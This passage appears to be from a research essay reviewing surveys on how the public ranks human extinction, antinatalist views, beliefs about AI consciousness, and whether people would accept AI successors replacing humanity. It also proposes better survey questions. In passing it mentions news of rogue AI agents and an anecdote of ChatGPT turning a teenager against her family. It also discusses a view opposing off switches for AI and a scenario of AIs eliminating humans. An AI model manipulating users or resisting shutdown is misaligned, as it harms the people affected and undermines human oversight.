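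In Study 2, participants ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8), and preventing extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3. Healthcare (2.6), poverty (2.8), education (3.5), homelessness (4.2) and law and order (5.1) ranked higher, and only transportation (5.9) and car crashes (6.7) ranked lower.

It is easy to agree that something should be the highest priority, and the same person might agree again if the next statement were about healthcare, but in a ranking they can put only one issue first.

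Participants were also split over extinction, which the average rank doesn't show. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.7, higher than for any other issue. It would have been about 2.3 if participants had placed extinction at random, so many people must have put it near the top or bottom of the list.

### The gap between 5% and 30%

The median Chinese participant put the chance of extinction at 15% and said it would have to be 40% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. Neither figure was significantly different, statistically, from the American one, although Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, partly because people in collectivist societies tend to be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese answers may be less reliable, since 59 of the 202 Chinese participants failed an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 Americans. In both countries,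 most participants (71% of Americans and 64% of Chinese) set a threshold higher than their own estimate.

Suppose that society should prioritize whichever problem does the most expected harm, and that money would do about as much good on any of them. Someone with a 30% threshold then thinks that a 30% chance of extinction is as bad as the worst of society's present problems, so extinction itself would be about three times as bad as that problem.

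If we count only deaths, a 30% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent to 2.4 billion deaths, or 24 million a year over a century. That is about two-fifths of all deaths in the world each year. Poverty might do that much harm if we include suffering, so an equivalence theorist could defend the threshold, though it looks high. A 5% chance is equivalent to four million deaths a year, and an equivalence theorist could easily think poverty is worse than that.

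A further-loss theorist who accepts Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives would set a very different threshold, a one-in-four-million chance of extinction, because those lives outnumber 2.4 billion by about four million to one. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction is about 200,000 times higher.

Such a theorist would be especially surprised because the Americans in Study 1a had put lost progress and future generations among the strongest reasons for calling extinction bad. They may care about these things only modestly, and they may also doubt that money would help much. About 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but that includes anyone who expects only a small reduction. If a huge programme could remove only a tenth of the risk, while the same money would solve the rival problem, a 30% threshold would imply that extinction is about 33 times as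 bad as that problem, which is still far below Bostrom's figure.

The percentages people gave may not mean much, though. In Study 1a, 63% of participants agreed that preventing extinction should be the top priority, but only 29% gave numbers implying that extinction is already likely enough for that. At least a third of the sample therefore contradicted themselves. These people may have written "30%" to mean "a serious chance".

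The 5% estimate is not firm either. The median in Study 4's control group was 12%, perhaps because the question mentioned examples such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The median threshold was between 20% and 40% in every group that answered without any intervention, so it is clearer that a gap exists than how large it is.

### Two attempts to change people's priorities

In Study 3, the researchers tried to lower people's thresholds with a technique called unit asking. Charities can use it by asking donors what they would give to one needy child before asking about a whole group. One group of participants was first asked about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. All participants answered the same question about a risk that would kill the world's population, which is eight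 thousand times as large. If only the number of deaths mattered, someone who set a threshold of 20% for the city should set one of 0.0025% for the world.

The median threshold for the world was 20% among people who hadn't considered the city and 9.5% among those who had. Those who had considered the city were also less likely to set a threshold above their own estimate (63%, compared with 75% of those who hadn't). But considering the city had no clear effect on how participants then weighed preventing extinction against five current issues, including healthcare and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

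In Study 4, researchers taught one group for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. In this group, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the group to apply the method to extinction.

The training hardly changed people's thresholds (a median of 20%, against 22% in the control group) or their priorities. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group, so more of them thought extinction wasn't likely enough to be the top priority (77%, against 61%). The lesson may have made people more careful with probabilities, or the examples may have suggested that disasters are usually unlikely.

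An earlier version of the paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, concludes in its abstract that people's judgments about priority "appear relatively fixed". The evidence for this is fairly weak because the city question moved only about 12% of participants across their own threshold. If each of them had raised the priority of extinction by a full point, the average would have risen by only 0.12. That is about what the researchers observed, and it is too little for a study of this size to detect. The city question may also have led people to write a smaller number without changing what they believed.

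Another reason for doubt is that the two control groups leaned in opposite directions, towards preventing extinction in Study 3 (0.54) and towards current issues in Study 4 (−0.68). Both groups were Americans from the same website, surveyed two months apart. Participants in Study 3 had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, and their question stated that extinction meant the whole population being killed. Those in Study 4 had first estimated how likely extinction was. The article doesn't explain the difference between the groups, which is about twelve times as large as the effect of the city question. People's priorities may depend heavily on how researchers ask about them, even if arguments do little to change them.

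### Voters who expect extinction but name other issues

The American magazine The Argument reports a similar gap in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), based on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but named other issues.

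So only about 2% of voters both expected AI to end humanity and named AI, which is roughly 7% of those who expected it to. Another 4% named AI without expecting this, which is about 5% of the remaining voters. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but people who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to name it.

A voter who has only two choices can still care about a third issue, so "don't care" is too strong. But AI was probably not a close third for most people. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in October 2026. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

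Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, suggests that Americans are not really indifferent. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The poll followed news of rogue AI agents, so concern may have been lower when The Argument's poll ran in the spring. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, as a commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out about a similar YouGov question. Some people may answer based on how likely they think the outcome is, while others may just mean that it would be terrible.

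Another possibility is that many of the 27% don't really believe it. Polls differ a good deal in how many people call such an outcome likely. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports 53%, though "destroying" humanity could leave survivors. In the 2024 paper, 57% also agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5% must have agreed with both statements. Some participants may simply have been inclined to agree, though the two statements are compatible, since people could use a controllable AI to kill everyone.

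The Argument's pollsters think the belief is sincere but abstract. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

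Helplessness may also play a part. In Study 2, Coleman and colleagues asked how much various people and institutions could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave governments 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone who feels powerless alone but thinks the government could help has a reason to make AI a voting issue, so helplessness would explain the poll better if voters also thought the government wouldn't act. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79% worried that the government had no plan for the loss of whole industries to AI, and 57% said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up. Those questions were about jobs and the pace of change, and people may feel differently about extinction.

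The reading that seems to fit best is that extinction is an abstract belief few people act on, which would explain why expecting it makes so little difference to the issues people name. The timescale may also matter. The question, as The Argument reports it, doesn't specify a date, and a voter who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years can reasonably worry about rent first. A pollster could test these explanations by asking the 25% when they expect extinction and whether they think any politician could prevent it.

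### People who call extinction good or neutral

In Coleman and colleagues' three surveys, between 6.5% and 9.1% of participants said extinction in the next 100 years would be good, and between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The figures for the United States and China were similar.

The first group is only about 42 people across all three surveys, and some of them may have clicked the wrong answer or been joking. The second group is harder to dismiss, but it probably includes people who had no opinion, since the question had no "don't know" option.

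Some people in these groups also changed their answer when the question changed. In Study 2, 66% of participants said extinction would be bad. When the next question asked how bad it would be on the seven-point scale, 74% chose a number above the midpoint (the average was 5.6). So at least 8% of participants chose a number above the midpoint even though they hadn't called extinction bad.

Better evidence may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, a research project that began in May 2025 and runs until April 2028. It will use nationally representative surveys of Americans to study, among other things, whether some people are indifferent to extinction or positive about it. ORI calls it the first systematic study of the subject.

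### Welcoming the end of the world

Some religious believers look forward to the end of the world. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire on beliefs about the end of the world through six pilot studies, then gave it to 1,409 Americans. It measures how near people think the end is, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think a god or other supernatural force will, how much personal control they think they have over it, and whether they think it will ultimately be good or bad.

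About a third of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. This can be consistent with a median estimate of 5% for extinction over a whole century, because the two questions are about different things. Billet explained in an interview, which LatestLY's *American apocalypse* reprinted, that by "the end of the world" some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to get a variety of views, so the sample may not match the country as a whole.

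In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), evangelicals and Muslims, unlike nonreligious participants, tended to see the end more positively, as a necessary step towards something better. Evangelicals who hope for Christ's return expect people to live on afterwards, so welcoming his return isn't the same as welcoming human extinction. Belief in an afterlife may still make extinction easier to contemplate. In two of the five experiments in *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting humanity's end.

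Billet and colleagues also had each participant read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI. Participants then said how severe it was, how much of the harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. People who thought the end of the world was near were more willing to support such measures, while those who thought a god would cause it were less willing.

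The second result counts against an economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), in which a higher risk of extinction weakens people's incentive to prevent it because they become more impatient to consume before the disaster comes. Billet's participants did not give up on the future in this way, though supporting martial law in a questionnaire is easier than paying for prevention.

People who saw the end as good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action against it, which puzzled the researchers. Billet suggested to the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter in the apocalypse and a utopia will follow. That would explain the tolerance. The belief that their actions matter might also explain their support for extreme action, since UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who felt personal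 control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic interventions.

### Antinatalists

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. On his view, a child who is never born avoids all of life's pain and loses nothing. If everybody acted on antinatalism, humanity would die out.

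*Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* describes a questionnaire that measures agreement with antinatalism. In a sample from the general public, people who scored higher tended to be less satisfied with their lives, less conservative, and less inclined to share other people's feelings. The last finding is a little surprising because antinatalism often starts from sympathy with those who suffer, but it doesn't bear on whether Benatar's argument is sound.

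The researchers also tested 99 self-described antinatalists from Reddit, who scored 2.8 standard deviations higher than the general public. If scores follow a bell curve, the average antinatalist scored higher than over 99% of ordinary participants. But the scale is about the ethics of having children, so a high score doesn't show that someone wants humanity to end.

Looser definitions of antinatalism give much larger numbers. *The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland* reports that 38% of 1,240 respondents to an online survey in 2022 were antinatalists, but it counts anyone who has no children and wants none, including people who don't object to others having children.

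Worry about overpopulation is also a poor sign that someone would welcome human extinction. In March 2026, 62% of Americans called overpopulation a serious problem for the world, according to YouGov's *What Americans think about overpopulation, birth rates, and children*. Yet only 5% would ideally have had fewer children than they did, and 47% wanted more. More respondents agreed than disagreed (41% to 35%) that humanity must balance births and deaths or "breed itself into oblivion", a warning that only makes sense if oblivion is bad.

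Even people who want humanity to end may not want AI to replace it. An antinatalist who thinks it is wrong to create a being that will suffer has the same reason not to create conscious machines.

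## Whether people would accept AI successors in humanity's place

Almost nobody has asked the public whether it would be acceptable for AIs to replace humanity. Only one survey seems to have included a direct question about this, a 2017 online poll with self-selected participants. Pollsters have since asked about related subjects, such as whether anyone should build a superintelligence, but we can't infer from the answers how many people would accept replacement.

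### Twelve futures to choose from

Tegmark ran the 2017 poll alongside his book *Life 3.0*. One question in the poll was which of twelve possible futures people preferred. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each future in a sentence or two. In Descendants, "AIs replace humans, but give us a graceful exit", and we see them as worthy heirs, much as parents are proud of a child who is cleverer than they are. In Conquerors, an AI decides that we are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of us by a method we don't understand.

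Humanity also dies out in a third future, Self-destruction, but by killing itself before anyone builds a superintelligence. Humans survive in the other nine. In some of these, AIs are their neighbours, rulers, servants or zookeepers, and in the rest nobody builds a superintelligence.

In two of the twelve futures, AIs replace humanity, peacefully in one and violently in the other. Neither description mentions whether the AIs are conscious or happy, although Tegmark asked elsewhere in the poll whether people would want their own AI helper to be conscious. "Unsure" is not one of the twelve futures, but the questionnaire may have offered it separately.

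Tegmark published the results after 14,866 people had taken part. He showed the breakdown as a chart, without a written figure for Descendants. A figure wouldn't show how many people found Descendants acceptable, because the question asked which future they liked best. If 30% of participants found it acceptable, but only a tenth of those liked it better than the other eleven futures, its share would be 3%.

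Even a small share for Descendants might include some jokes and careless clicks, since someone who clicks at random has a one in twelve chance of choosing it. The share for Conquerors would help estimate how many, because hardly anyone could sincerely prefer it. Even a person who wanted humanity gone would have little reason to choose it over Descendants. If Conquerors got 2% and Descendants 3%, jokes and careless clicks could account for most of the Descendants share.

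The wording is also flattering to the AIs. It compares them to a gifted child and describes us as already approving of them, so participants who like the scenario may be responding to the image of happy parents. Schubert and colleagues removed the word "peace" from Parfit's comparison to avoid this kind of influence. Suspicious participants might react the opposite way, because "making us view them" as worthy could mean that the AIs have manipulated us.

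The participants selected themselves, so their large number doesn't make the results much more representative, though a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. They also answered five years before ChatGPT was released, when few people had ever had a conversation with an AI.

### How far the wording could move the result

Imagine 100 people whose views never change:

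- 50 want human beings in particular to continue, and reject every kind of replacement.
- 20 object only to harm to people who exist, and accept any replacement that harms nobody.
- 14 accept a harmless replacement if the successors are conscious and happy, but not otherwise.
- 16 have no opinion.

The table shows how they might answer four versions of the question.

| Version | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unsure |
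|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone | 0 | 84 | 16 |
| Humanity dwindles by choice; nothing about what the AIs are like | 23 | 61 | 16 |
| Humanity dwindles by choice; the AIs are conscious and happy | 34 | 50 | 16 |
| The same, but without an "unsure" option | 42 | 58 | – |

The numbers are invented, but they show that acceptance could range from 0% to 42% without anyone changing their mind. In the second row, 3 of the 14 people who care about consciousness assume that the AIs have it. Even that may be too high, since Lucius Caviola, who has worked on many of the studies of extinction, said in the PRISM podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. In the last row, the people with no opinion have to pick a side, and they split evenly.

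In real polls on futuristic subjects, the undecided group can be much larger than 16%. In the LessWrong post *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a blogger describes paying a polling service to ask Americans unusual questions. On space colonisation, 37% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 47% took neither side. If the poll had forced that last group to choose, support could have been anywhere from 37% to 84%.

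Participants may not answer as if the AIs are conscious, even when told that they are. The blogger asked people whether they would choose to live forever, and many of those with doubts were worried about overpopulation and inequality. The answers hardly changed in a second version of the question, which stated that both problems had been solved. The blogger guesses that the stated worries weren't the real objection. People may instead have ignored the assurance because they didn't believe it. One commenter on the post knows people who say no to any hypothetical question about something they think is impossible. If Caviola's figure is right, most participants asked about conscious AIs could likewise disregard the premise.

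It also matters whether the description says the AIs are happy, because someone who learns only that they are conscious might worry that they suffer. Caviola and a colleague surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, who were divided over whether such minds would have good lives but leaned slightly towards optimism. Ordinary participants are therefore unlikely to agree on this unless they are told.

Answers also depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters that June. When the only alternative was to allow local data centres with no AI rules, 57% wanted to ban them. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules. Someone might likewise prefer AI successors to a dead planet, as Lavazza and Vilaça do, but reject them if humanity could survive.

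Finally, people can find replacement acceptable without thinking it good. The 20 people who object only to harm would call a harmless replacement acceptable, but if the question were whether it would be a good thing, most of them might say no. Acceptance would then appear to fall by more than half.

### Uploaded minds and humanlike robots

Studies of mind uploading are probably the closest substitute for direct evidence, because participants judge a future being that runs on a computer. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues have studied who approves of uploading and who finds it immoral. According to *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), people who believed in an afterlife approved of uploading less than nonbelievers did. Among people who were unsure about an afterlife, those who felt strongly that their lives mattered answered like believers, while those who felt this only weakly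 answered like nonbelievers.

One explanation in the paper is that people with a strong sense of mattering expect to leave a legacy, and so have less use for a digital afterlife. If this is right, the same feeling could make them more open to AI successors. A novelist who hopes her books will outlive her might feel little need to have her brain copied, but be glad if AIs kept reading her books after humans died out.

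The two questions also differ in what happens to everyone else. When one person uploads, billions of ordinary humans remain, so approving of that doesn't show that someone would accept a world without any. Even if all of humanity uploaded, many people would say it had survived in another form. Someone with the human-continuation view could support this and still be appalled by AIs built from scratch as successors.

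People may approve of uploading simply because they don't want to die. In the LessWrong polls, 66% of Americans said they would live forever in perfect health if they could change their mind at any time, and only 14% said they wouldn't. But the method also matters, as only 27% favoured having their bodies preserved after death so that someone could revive them a few decades later, and 46% were opposed.

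Disapproval of uploading is no easier to interpret. A participant who thinks an upload is only a copy may regard uploading as suicide, but that is no reason to object to AI successors, which aren't supposed to be the same people as anyone who died.

An experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) concerns robots that were never human. Participants imagined robots "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally" and rated their moral concern for them on 100-point scales. Some participants read that the robots wear out over time, as people do, while others read that humans send them into radioactive mines, where they die early.

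Strong concern for the robots would support the first step in the successionist argument, that a mind's species doesn't matter. But people can be concerned about robots without wanting them to replace humanity, just as most people who object to cruelty to dogs wouldn't want dogs to replace us. The experiment doesn't test whether people would accept replacement, because its robots live alongside humans and participants don't have to choose between them.

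### Whether to build a superintelligence

Polls about superintelligence are less direct evidence, since they are about building the AI that might replace us. In the LessWrong polls, 6% of Americans thought building it would be a good idea and 75% thought it would be a bad one. People who want companies to go ahead and create our successors should mostly be among the 6%, so the result is some evidence that such people are rare.

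However, more people might accept replacement than this suggests, because someone could be happy to leave the future to wise and gentle AIs but expect the first superintelligence to be neither. The answers also seem a little unreliable. When the blogger asked about AI that repeatedly improves itself, 12% called it a good idea and 69% a bad one, although such an AI would be one of the most likely ways to get a superintelligence.

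The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of likely voters thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, while 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure. A larger share, 86%, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Sutton objects to keeping such a switch, so few voters seem to share his view of how we should treat AI.

But these questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. A voter who wants an off switch for an AI system built by a company they distrust may also never have considered whether humans should keep control for the next ten thousand years.

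The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, asked 2,000 American adults similar questions in the autumn of 2025. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that most people did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* adds that 64% wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed that it would be safe and controllable.

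In the same announcement, Tegmark says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This figure seems to come from the finding that only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The other 95% would include people who want fast development with some rules and anyone with no opinion. Someone could easily make the same mistake with a poll on replacement. In the third row of the table above, 50 people call replacement unacceptable, but 66 do not call it acceptable, and a headline writer could use either number.

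### A moral duty to develop AI

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey published by the Institute for Family Studies in January 2026, might look like a test of successionist ideas. The survey covered almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents from six states. Respondents saw statements by five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names. One came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". Among voters, 32% agreed with his statement, 31% disagreed and the rest did neither, making it the least popular of the five. The most popular, with 60% agreement, was Pope Leo XIV's call for people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment.

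Andreessen says our obligation to create advanced AI is "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future", so he is arguing that AI benefits human beings. Someone who agrees with him may be looking forward to their grandchildren growing up with better medicine. The 32% therefore isn't a reliable measure of sympathy for successionism, even though Faggella also speaks of a duty to create advanced AI.

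The statement also combines the claims that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created, that we shouldn't fear it as a risk, and that we are obliged to develop it. Someone who disagrees with the statement may be rejecting only one of these. A successionist might well fear AI as a risk, because companies in a hurry could build successors that nobody should want.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. About 27% agreed that "humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of artificial intelligence", and 44% disagreed. The same people responded more favorably to a similar statement, that it would be irresponsible not to create AI given the potential benefits. On that, 36% agreed and 34% disagreed.

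Eom and colleagues first explained to participants what AI is, with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films. It is very unlikely that anyone who had just read this thought the question was about AI replacing humanity. Toscano and Stone conclude from their own results that Americans don't feel morally obliged to advance AI. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show whether Americans would object to AI succeeding humanity.

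### Fear of AI

Polls on whether people fear that AI will destroy humanity are the easiest to find, but they are the weakest substitute for polls on whether people would accept AI successors. Some, like the one by The Argument, measure only how likely people think this destruction is, not how they feel about it.

When polls do measure dread, it is mostly dread of being killed, which would worry even a convinced successionist. Faggella looks for a "worthy" successor because he thinks we could get an unworthy one. People who fear extinction may also be picturing a world without successors. For example, if terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the AIs.

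Many fears of AI have nothing to do with extinction. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 36% of voters called AI "a big threat". One parent wrote in the comments that ChatGPT had befriended their teenage daughter and turned her against her family.

Lack of fear also doesn't show acceptance, because people who think superhuman AI is impossible have no reason to fear it, even if they would object to being replaced. In the LessWrong polls, only 25% of Americans in mid-2025 thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and 35% did about half a year later.

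### A question that would measure acceptance

A better question would describe a replacement that harms nobody, and would say what the successors are like. It could read:

> Imagine that, over several centuries, people everywhere freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, until there are no human beings left. Nobody kills, forces or tricks anyone, and the last people live long and comfortable lives. AIs that humans built live on. They are not copies of human minds. They are conscious, and their lives are as good as the best human lives today.
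>
> Would it be acceptable or unacceptable for AIs to take humanity's place in this way?

The options would be "completely acceptable", "mostly acceptable", "mostly unacceptable", "completely unacceptable" and "not sure".

To find out what people object to, a researcher could randomly assign participants to different versions of the scenario. One change would be to have the AIs painlessly kill everyone in their sleep. Another would be to have the AIs feel nothing, though their behavior is unchanged. Testing each change alone, both together, and neither would take four groups. With about 350 people in each, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% acceptance in one group and 40% in another. That comes to 1,400 people, not many more than in an ordinary national poll. It might be hard to find a pollster willing to run the versions with killing, since the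 LessWrong blogger's pollster objected even to a clause reminding people that they could die at any time.

Participants should then say whether anyone in the story was killed and whether the AIs could feel, to check that they understood the description. *Anti Robot Speciesism* used this kind of check. It would be best to report failing participants' answers separately instead of dropping them, because people who can't believe in a conscious machine may be a large part of the public.

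A second question would supply the alternatives:

> Here are three possible futures. They last equally long and contain the same number of lives, all of them equally good. Please rank them from best to worst. You can give two or more the same rank, or answer "not sure".
>
> - Only humans live on.
> - Only AIs live on.
> - Humans and AIs live on side by side.

People who care only about how much well-being the future holds should rank all three futures equally, while those who want humanity to continue should put the AI-only future last, even if they called it acceptable in the first question. Most successionists expect AIs to have far more good lives than humans could, so the study should ask another group of participants to rank the same futures with ten times as many lives in the AI-only one. Anyone who still put that future last would be accepting a tenth as many good lives to keep humans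 in the world.

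## Where the public and successionists disagree

Only about a fifth of the British and American public find extinction uniquely bad. This doesn't necessarily mean that most people care little about humanity's future, and so shouldn't mind if AIs took it over.

One problem with this inference is that many people who pick the gap between no catastrophe and near-extinction are thinking of the victims, and a violent replacement would have as many victims as any other way of killing everyone. They may also think losing the future would be terrible, but less terrible than billions of deaths.

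People who hope that AIs will fill the galaxy with happy minds care a great deal about the future, so the inference also rests on a mistaken assumption that people who accept AI successors don't care much about it. Nobody seems to have asked successionists about the three outcomes, but most of them would presumably find extinction uniquely bad, as people who work to prevent it do. The two groups disagree about whether a future with AIs in place of humans could contain what they both value.

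### Adding successors to the account

In the simple account of how people weigh the deaths against the future, D is the harm of everyone dying and L is the value of the future that extinction destroys, including any value people place on humanity continuing. To deal with replacement, we have to count that last value separately. We now use H for the value of humanity's own continuation and L for everything else of value in the future, such as happiness and discoveries.

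Let c be the share of L that AI successors carry. It is 0 if the AIs feel nothing and achieve nothing of value, 1 if they do as well as humans would have, and more than 1 if they do better. It could be negative if the AIs' lives were miserable.

Compared with a future in which humanity goes on, the costs are:

- Extinction without successors: D + L + H
- Violent replacement: D + L(1 − c) + H
- Peaceful replacement: L(1 − c) + H

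Here are four imaginary people, each of whom sets D at 100.

Dina counts only deaths, so her L and H are both 0, and what the AIs are like makes no difference to her. She scores the harm of violent replacement at 100 and that of peaceful replacement at 0.

Femi holds the further-loss view and sets L at 200 and H at 0. He thinks there is only a 10% chance that AIs could have experiences, but that if they could, they would do exactly as well as humans, so his c is 0.1. For him, peaceful replacement is a loss of 200 × 0.9 = 180, and violent replacement is a loss of 280.

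Hana holds the human-continuation view. Her L is 20 and her H is 30. She grants that AIs would live as well as we do, so her c is 1. For her, peaceful replacement is a loss of 20 × 0 + 30 = 30, and violent replacement is a loss of 130.

Sven is a successionist. Like Femi, he sets L at 200 and H at 0, but he sets c at 1.4. By his values, peaceful replacement is a loss of 200 × (−0.4) = −80, which is a gain of 80. Violent replacement is a loss of 20.

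| Person | Extinction without successors | Violent replacement | Peaceful replacement | Finds extinction uniquely bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 100 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Femi | 300 | 280 | 180 | Yes |
| Hana | 150 | 130 | 30 | No |
| Sven | 300 | 20 | −80 | Yes |

The last column follows from the 80% version of the question, in which someone finds extinction uniquely bad if L + H is more than 60. Dina and Hana give the same answer to that question, but only Hana objects to a peaceful replacement. Femi and Sven also agree about extinction, but Femi objects to peaceful replacement more than anyone else in the table, while Sven welcomes it.

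The extinction question does limit how strongly someone can object. If a person doesn't find extinction uniquely bad, their L + H is at most 0.6D, so they can't consider a peaceful replacement worse than that unless the successors are miserable. But 0.6D is as bad as 4.8 billion deaths, so they could still object very strongly. The limit also doesn't apply to people who doubt that humanity would recover from a near-extinction.

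The inference holds for people like Dina, as long as the replacement is peaceful. There are probably few such people, since most participants found extinction uniquely bad after reading about a future utopia.

If Sven's c were 2 instead of 1.4, the net loss from violent replacement would be 100 − 200 = −100, and he would have to count killing everyone as a gain overall. A successionist who expects the AIs' future to be astronomically better than ours faces the same problem, and can avoid it only by holding that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Sutton's insistence that change should be voluntary looks like a rule of this kind, but the account does not represent it.

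### Whether AIs can have experiences

Femi and Sven disagree only about c, mainly because Femi doubts that AIs can feel anything. Many members of the public share his doubt, though it is hard to tell how many.

The longest-running evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, conducts with nationally representative samples of Americans. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, from late 2021, with 1,232 participants. It defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

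The institute repeated the survey in 2023 and again in late 2024. In the 2024 wave, 35% of participants thought that AIs could someday be sentient, 25% thought they never could be, and 40% weren't sure, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. Seventeen percent thought that sentient AIs already existed.

Another survey, reported by Caviola (2025) in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, found more scepticism. In it, 44% of participants believed AI could never have feelings, 31% were uncertain and 25% considered it possible. Recruitment through Prolific, which is common in studies of this subject, does not seem to explain the difference. The AIMS researchers also gave their 2024 questionnaire to a Prolific sample, and just 25% of that sample ruled out sentient AIs.

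The order of the questions may be a better explanation. AIMS participants responded to dozens of statements on topics such as whether torturing sentient robots is wrong before saying whether such robots were possible. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their survey probably implied the robots were possible.

Caviola also describes an experiment that tested whether strong evidence would convince people that an AI has feelings. Participants imagined that in the year 2200 they had an hour-long video call with a new colleague, Emma, who was warm, friendly and just like a human in every way they could observe. They then learned that Emma was an AI, and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Participants rated how far Emma and some other beings, including an ant, had "real feelings, emotions, desires, and other internal mental states" on a scale from 0 to 100. On average they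 rated Emma below the ant, and 70% of them rated the ant higher.

The researchers then tried to make Emma more convincing. In one version participants knew her for a year, in another she was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and in another she had a lifelike robot body. Each change raised her ratings only slightly, at best to the level of the ant.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes similar experiments with a total of 3,455 participants. They found the largest effect when the AI had once been a human who gradually became a machine and kept their memories. This is close to Moravec's story of the robot surgeon, so his argument seems to persuade ordinary people as well as philosophers. But the argument applies to minds that were once human, and most successionists have in mind AIs that never were.

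Ratings of the most advanced AIs also varied widely, with many participants giving very low ratings and others very high ones. On average the public doubts that AIs have minds, but a sizeable minority does not.

Emma is imaginary, but people are at least as doubtful about real AIs they know. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities. On average, they thought ChatGPT was no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock.

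Comparing the public with AI researchers gives a different impression. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, chosen to be nationally representative, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The table shows each group's median probabilities.

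| An AI system with subjective experience | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

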